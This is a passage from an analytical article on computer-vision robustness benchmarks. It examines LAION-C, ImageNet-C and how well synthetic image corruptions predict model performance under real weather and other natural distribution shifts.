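where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance would produce. Suppose a person and a model are each right 60% of the time. Chance would make them both right on 36% of the images and both wrong on 16%, so $p_e$ is 0.52. If they actually agree on 70%, then $\kappa$ is 0.375. The measured values ranged from about 0 to 0.4, much as for older models.

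Some of the models' advantage probably comes from the background. At the higher levels, stickers cover almost the whole object, but a network might still recognise a boat from a few visible pixels of water. Li and colleagues accept that this can be an unintended shortcut. Using whatever remains visible is still a kind of generalisation, but relying on the background would help less if the boat were on land.

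Web-scale data does not clearly explain which models do well. A medium-sized vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, scored 47.1%, while one pretrained on LAION scored 36.4%. The LAION model uses larger image patches, which may be a disadvantage here, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

Li and colleagues also say that LAION-C separates models better than other tests. Across nine models pretrained on LAION, they report a standard deviation of about 27%, compared with about 10% on other common test sets. But they evaluated the models at all intensity levels, and accuracy ranges from nearly perfect to chance across those levels, which creates a wide spread even for a single model. The main results include four models pretrained on LAION, and the standard deviation of their overall scores is only about 10 points. Differences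 between levels therefore probably account for much of the 27%.

ImageNet-C and LAION-C rank models more similarly than the spread suggests. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the two rankings have a Kendall correlation of 0.66, which means that, ignoring ties, they agree on the better model in 83% of pairs. Agreement over all models may be higher, because restricting the comparison to good models tends to lower the correlation. If ImageNet-C scores mostly measured exposure and LAION-C scores mostly measured generalisation, the two would probably agree less often.

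These results cover models released by 2024, and nobody appears to have published LAION-C scores for a model released in 2026. Models have improved so much since 2024 that the 2025 table is a poor guide to how hard the benchmark is now.

### Can a model solve it?

A distortion that destroys the object would make any model fail, however well it generalises. To find out how much information the distortions left, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer on 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions.

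| Accuracy (%) | Before, all levels | After, all levels | After, strongest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 47.7 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 90.0 |
| Glitch | 69.8 | 96.8 | 93.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 92.5 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 73.7 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | 14.3 |

The network's accuracy on clean images from the same 16 categories hardly changed (99.8% before the extra training and 99.2% after). Its accuracy on images with the strongest vertical lines rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, which shows that these images still contain plenty of information about the object. With the strongest stickers, accuracy was 14.3% even after training, not far above guessing, so that level is of little use for measuring robustness.

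The starting figures for shapes and stickers, 64.4% and 24.6%, are doubtful because the paper's separate results for each level average 12.3% and 45.4% before the training. For the other four distortions, the two sets of figures agree to within about 1.5 points. The conclusion that training helps holds with either set.

Li and colleagues treat the accuracy after training as an upper limit that ordinary models should not be expected to reach. OpenAI's vision transformer had already exceeded it on the luminance checkerboard, scoring 98.6% against 97.8%, so there is almost no room for improvement on that distortion.

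The experiment also gives the exposure argument its most direct support. Including the vertical lines in training cut the error rate on them from 48.8% to 6.4%, which shows how much familiarity can contribute to a high score. However, this training concentrated on exactly the distortions in the test, giving far more exposure than a web-trained model gets to blur or noise.

### Stand-ins for the unforeseen

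Li and colleagues defend LAION-C's distortions as stand-ins for unforeseen inputs, although few deployed cameras will ever record one of them, a mosaic made of other photographs. Because nobody can list every unforeseen corruption, researchers can test a model on six that it is unlikely to have seen and hope that the results carry over to others.

LAION-C can reveal failures that ImageNet-C misses. Yang and colleagues tested methods that adjust a network during testing, using the unlabelled test images. One of these methods, Tent, adjusts the network to make more confident predictions. It raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 49.8% to 58.1% but lowered it on LAION-C from 16.2% to 0.8%. The best method reached 26.3% on LAION-C. Increasing confidence probably helps only when a fair share of the network's predictions are already right.

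The reply lacks evidence that a model's LAION-C score predicts how it handles other unfamiliar damage. The results for the six distortions give some reason for doubt. EVA scored 97.2% on the checkerboard and 48.8% on the mosaic, so even within the benchmark, accuracy on one distortion is a poor guide to accuracy on another. A model's accuracy on a seventh could fall almost anywhere in that range. Some of the distortions are also closer to real damage than others. The shapes and stickers hide parts of an object, as leaves or dirt do, while the mosaic has no obvious counterpart outside art.

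Novelty also depends on the model. Li and colleagues measured it against LAION, but OpenAI and Google do not publish the training data of GPT-4o and Gemini, so researchers cannot check whether the distortions are new to those models. The distortions may also stop being new if later models train on LAION-C, which is publicly available. Li and colleagues ask others not to train on it except for analysis, but developers who collect images from the web may do so without noticing. The fine-tuning experiment shows that a model trained on these distortions can get very high scores on most of them.

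Researchers who train their own models can change the training data instead of the test, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with artistic styles. If they removed the blurred pictures from a web collection and trained a model on the rest, ordinary blur would be new to it, and they could test generalisation with damage that cameras actually produce. The filtering would have to be very thorough, because a few thousand missed pictures might be enough for the model to learn about blur. This approach also requires training a large model from scratch, so it can't be used to test one that a company has already released.

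## Checking synthetic corruptions against real weather and other natural shifts

Researchers can also judge a set of corruptions by whether models' performance on it predicts their performance on unaltered images. These images may differ from the training set in weather, camera, place or style, and researchers call such differences natural distribution shifts. Laugros and colleagues compared selections of corruptions this way in 2021, but two studies from the summer of 2020 had already disagreed about whether robustness to synthetic corruptions carries over to natural shifts at all.

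### Accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The models included 78 with ordinary training, 86 with a technique meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on much more data. The synthetic conditions included 38 corruption types, and the natural ones were ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and four tests made from video frames. Two of the video tests use single frames, while the other two count a model as right only if it also labels up to 20 similar neighbouring frames correctly.

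A more accurate model usually does better on every test set, so raw accuracy is a poor measure of robustness. Suppose one model is 80% accurate on the ordinary test set and 75% on the shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly better on the shifted images, but it loses 14 points where the first loses 5. Taori and colleagues therefore defined effective robustness, which compares a model's accuracy on shifted images with the accuracy one would expect from its clean accuracy:

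$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on the ordinary test set, and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the shifted one. $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy typical of ordinary models with the same clean accuracy. It comes from a straight line fitted to the ordinary models' two accuracies on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. For ImageNetV2 the line fitted almost perfectly ($r^2 = 1.00$).

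A method can raise effective robustness, $\rho$, and still be useless if it lowers clean accuracy so much that shifted accuracy also falls. Taori and colleagues also measured relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method causes. On one of the tests with neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 had an average effective robustness of 4.3 points but a relative robustness of −8.5 points. On average, they were more accurate on the shifted images than their low clean accuracy would predict, but less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50.

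Among the models without ordinary training, effective robustness to the average corruption was a weak predictor of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.24. For example, training a ResNet-50 with both DeepAugment and AugMix raised its average accuracy under corruption from 41.6% to 58.3%, but raised its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 only from −0.8 to −0.1 percentage points.

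### Evidence that some robustness carries over

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, argued against an early draft of that study. They collected four new test sets and tried larger networks, attention layers, more training data, and data augmentation, mostly starting from ResNet-50.

| Test set | What changes | Ordinary ResNet-50 | AugMix | DeepAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
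| Real Blurry Images | 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr | 58.7 | 54.4 | 54.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 paintings, toys and other renditions | 63.9 | 58.9 | 57.8 |
| StreetView StoreFronts | Shops in France, after training on North American ones | 56.7 | 55.4 | 59.1 |
| DeepFashion Remixed | Size, viewpoint, zoom and obstruction of clothes | 55.1 | 57.3 | 56.3 |

The first three rows give error rates in per cent (lower is better), and the last gives average precision (higher is better). Augmentation clearly helped with blurry photographs and renditions. It did little for images of French shops, whose architecture differs from that of North American shops. On the fashion images, AugMix gained 2.2 points under the shifts and 2.8 on unshifted images, so there is no sign of extra robustness.

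The blurry photographs are the most direct test of a synthetic corruption in either study, because ImageNet-C has four blurs meant to imitate them. Across the ten networks for which Hendrycks and colleagues report results, the correlation between average error on the synthetic blurs and error on the blurry photographs is 0.87 (calculated from their figures). It rises to 0.94 without the adversarially trained network, which did badly on both.

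Clean accuracy can't explain this result. The other nine networks had clean errors between 21.7% and 25.4%, and the one that did best on real blur, trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, had a slightly higher clean error than the ordinary ResNet-50. ImageNet-C's blurs ranked these networks well but exaggerated the differences between them. The error of the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix fell by 20 points on synthetic blur but by only 7 on real blur.

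Hendrycks and colleagues call their findings "a resounding validation of using synthetic benchmarks to measure model robustness". Their own results on images of shops and clothes don't support so strong a claim. They also conclude that no method helped consistently and that researchers should test on several shifts.

### Why both studies can be right

The two studies mostly disagree about which natural shifts matter. In the final version of their paper, Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their tests. The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R, although DeepAugment gave none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The conflict is therefore not explained by the studies' different measures of robustness. Across all the models, corruption robustness had a correlation of 0.35 with robustness on ImageNet-R, but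 the correlation was 0.76 among robust models trained without adversarial training.

Mintun and colleagues proposed that robustness carries over from synthetic to real changes when a network represents the two similarly. This fits much of the evidence, although they did not test it on real corruptions. Synthetic blur resembles real blur, whereas ImageNetV2's photographs have no particular damage that a synthetic corruption could imitate.

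The idea is harder to apply in advance, because Mintun and colleagues calculate similarity by applying two changes to the same images, and nobody can apply real fog to an existing photograph. Comparing foggy street scenes with unrelated clear ones would also measure differences between the streets. ImageNet-R fits the idea poorly too, since a painting of a toucan doesn't look much like a noisy or blurred photograph. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that augmentation helps there because it makes networks depend less on texture.

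Taori and colleagues also compared each corruption with each natural shift. The table gives some of the correlations in effective robustness, computed from ImageNet-C's published files. Both video columns come from the same collection.

| Synthetic corruption | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Single video frames | Neighbouring video frames | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
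| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.64 | 0.04 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Average of all corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.02 |

No single corruption predicts robustness to every natural shift. Among these corruptions, JPEG compression is the best predictor for neighbouring video frames but is nearly useless for ImageNetV2. Robustness to fog has a strong negative correlation with robustness across neighbouring frames, probably because adversarially trained networks resist small changes between frames but cope badly with low contrast. Adding more fog to a benchmark would therefore make its average score a worse predictor of stability in video and perhaps a slightly better predictor of performance on ObjectNet.

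Even these figures depend on how researchers produce the corruption. The correlation between brightness and ObjectNet falls from 0.48 to 0.11 when they brighten images in memory instead of using ImageNet-C's compressed files.

A high correlation also doesn't mean that training on the corruption would help. One network in the study, trained on images with altered saturation, lost only 1% of its accuracy when the saturation changed, compared with 12% for an ordinary network. But it lost 18% on neighbouring video frames, almost as much as the ordinary network's 19%.

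### Fifteen corruptions against real night, rain, snow and fog

None of these natural test sets contains bad weather as such. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared synthetic corruptions with real weather for semantic segmentation, which means labelling every pixel in a picture as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They used models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes photographed in ordinary weather in 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. They list 26 combinations of network parts for this dataset, from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023).

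They tested each model in two ways:

1. They applied ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions to the 500 Cityscapes validation images. They used only severity 3, because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong for such tasks.
2. They ran the same model, without further training, on ACDC, a collection of real street scenes photographed at night and in rain, snow and fog.

The score was mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is an average over the classes. For each class, intersection over union is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the correct answer assign to the class, divided by the number that at least one of them does. Agnihotri and colleagues calculated the correlation between the models' synthetic and real scores. The last column below converts each correlation into the share of model pairs that the synthetic test would rank in the same order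 as the real one, assuming the scores are roughly normally distributed. Guessing would give 50%.

| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation | Pairs in the same order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all fifteen | ACDC as a whole | 0.759 | 77 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59 |

Each model's worst score over the fifteen corruptions correlated slightly more strongly with its ACDC score than its mean score did. Two other measures of segmentation accuracy gave similar results, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.86, so the finding doesn't depend on using mIoU.

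Agnihotri and colleagues concluded that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones when comparing models, and that "we do not need to go into the wild to capture images". They also acknowledged that the match is poor for some individual corruptions.

### How far the correlation supports the conclusion

The synthetic test orders nearly a quarter of model pairs wrongly, so despite an encouraging correlation of 0.759, it cannot replace a real test when a manufacturer has to choose between two models for a car. The correlation estimate is also imprecise. Its 95% interval would run from about 0.53 to 0.89 if the 26 models were independent, but many share the same components.

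The main weakness is that the analysis doesn't control for clean performance. A newer, better model tends to score higher on both noisy Cityscapes images and rainy ACDC images, even if the noise is unrelated to rain. In *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, members of the same group found that clean performance correlated with worst-case performance under corruption for both segmentation and object detection, and that transformer-based models withstood corruptions better than convolutional networks. Part of the 0.759 may therefore reflect only the difference between newer and older designs.

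The possible size of this effect follows from the formula for a partial correlation. Let $r_{sr}$ be the correlation between synthetic and real scores, and let $r_{sc}$ and $r_{rc}$ be their correlations with the clean score. The correlation that remains after allowing for clean performance is

$$r_{sr\cdot c} = \frac{r_{sr} - r_{sc}\,r_{rc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sc}^2)(1-r_{rc}^2)}}$$

If clean performance had a correlation of 0.7 with each of the others, 0.53 of the 0.759 would remain. With 0.8 for each, 0.33 would remain, and with 0.87, almost nothing. (These values are invented, because the paper doesn't report the real ones.)

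One study found correlations near 0.95 between accuracy under colour changes and robustness in video. When Taori and colleagues later controlled for clean accuracy, they found correlations between 0.1 and 0.5, although they also used more carefully cleaned videos. The same correction would be easy to make for ACDC by fitting a line that predicts a model's ACDC score from its clean Cityscapes score, then checking whether robustness to corruption predicts which models lie above the line.

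General quality probably isn't the whole explanation, since it should have raised the correlations for fog and brightness as well. But those correlations could be low for another reason. If most of the models score about the same under moderate synthetic fog, small accidental differences decide their order, and the correlation with any real test will be low even if the fog is realistic. Testing at several severities would help distinguish the two explanations. Agnihotri and colleagues call this a useful extension that they lacked the resources to make.

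Scores on real photographs also depend on more than the weather. ACDC's photographs come from areas similar to those in Cityscapes, but a model can still lose points because the camera or the streets differ. Both collections consist of driving scenes, so a set of corruptions that accurately predicts how street models rank in snow may not do so for wildlife classifiers.

### The name of a corruption is a poor guide

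Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did (0.680 against 0.349). The frost corruption overlays a partly transparent photograph of ice on the whole image, which obscures the scene much as fog does. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and fog may look similar to a model. The difference could also be partly chance, because with so few models the 95% intervals for the two values overlap considerably.

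Brightness was a poor match for night because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes pictures lighter, while night makes them darker and adds headlights, reflections and sensor noise. Synthetic snow did best, although Agnihotri and colleagues note that it looks different from real snow to a person. Human judgments of visual resemblance are evidently not a reliable guide to prediction either.

Becker and colleagues point out that "fog" means different things in different fields. In ImageNet-C it is an algorithm meant to stress a model, while in driving research it is usually a physical simulation based on distance and visibility, like the depth-aware fog in 3D Common Corruptions. Depth-aware fog might well predict performance in ACDC's real fog better than ImageNet-C's version does. Agnihotri and colleagues plan to include the 3D corruptions in later work.

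### Other tasks

Researchers have since made similar comparisons outside classification and segmentation, with mixed results. *Towards Robust Semantic Correspondence* (2025) studies models that find matching points in two pictures, such as the same ear on two different dogs. It compares nine training methods on synthetic corruptions and on naturally degraded photographs from an existing dataset. The top two methods were the same, in the same order, on both. But on the real photographs the best method scored 64.5 against 62.8 for the untreated baseline, and plain AugMix scored slightly below the baseline. Because the real photographs had no clean versions, the comparison could not separate robustness from general accuracy.

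*GRAPE-Bench* (November 2026) found the opposite for models that answer questions about driving videos. MiniCPM-V 4.5-8B beat Cosmos-Reason2-8B on all four synthetic corruptions but lost to it under each of the four matching real conditions. A reversal this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance. However, it involves only one pair of models, and the questions may explain some of it, because 1,716 of them were written specially for the real driving videos. Still, a user who chose between these two models based on synthetic rain could have picked the wrong one for real rain.

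Agreement between scores may be the wrong test for some systems. *Failure or Drift?* (2026) examines programs that use a single camera's video to map their surroundings and track their own position. An error in one frame affects the map and every later position, so a small difference between synthetic and real fog can grow into a large difference in the final path. The study therefore checks whether systems fail in the same way and rank in the same order under synthetic and real corruptions, without requiring the errors to be the same size.

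Some benchmarks still lack such a comparison. *CrowdCC* matches its rain and snow to real photographs only in appearance, and *SemSegBench & DetecBench* tests object detectors only on synthetic corruptions.

### Fitting the benchmark to the weather that is available

If prediction is the goal, a benchmark builder could keep the corruptions that best match real test sets. For ACDC, that would mean keeping snow and frost and dropping fog and brightness. But a good match with the same data would then no longer be evidence that the choice was sound, because that data was used to choose the corruptions.

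Chance alone can make a synthetic corruption appear to match a real test. If 26 models are scored on fifteen corruptions that are unrelated to the real test and to one another, the highest of the fifteen correlations with the real scores will still be about 0.35 on average. Choosing among combinations of corruptions makes a chance match more likely, because there are many more candidates.

Using more models reduces the role of chance, but the choice of corruptions still depends on which real test sets the builder has. In the results of Taori and colleagues, a builder targeting ImageNetV2 would choose brightness and saturation, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.55. A builder targeting neighbouring video frames would choose JPEG compression, at 0.80, and leave out brightness, at 0.22. Neither choice would work well for the other target. Laugros and colleagues had the same problem with their five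 natural test sets.

A fairer test would hold out some real conditions when choosing corruptions. For example, a benchmark builder could choose corruptions using ACDC's night, rain and snow images, then check how well performance on those corruptions predicts performance on its fog images. Accurate predictions would give some reason to trust the selection for a condition it was not fitted to. Dust, glare or a cracked lens could still affect models quite differently, and Taori and colleagues warn that their seven shifts surely miss others.

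Researchers with labelled photographs of real fog can test models on them directly, so they have less need for synthetic fog. Synthetic corruptions would be most useful for conditions with too few labelled photographs, but that shortage also prevents researchers from checking whether results on the synthetic images predict performance in the real conditions.
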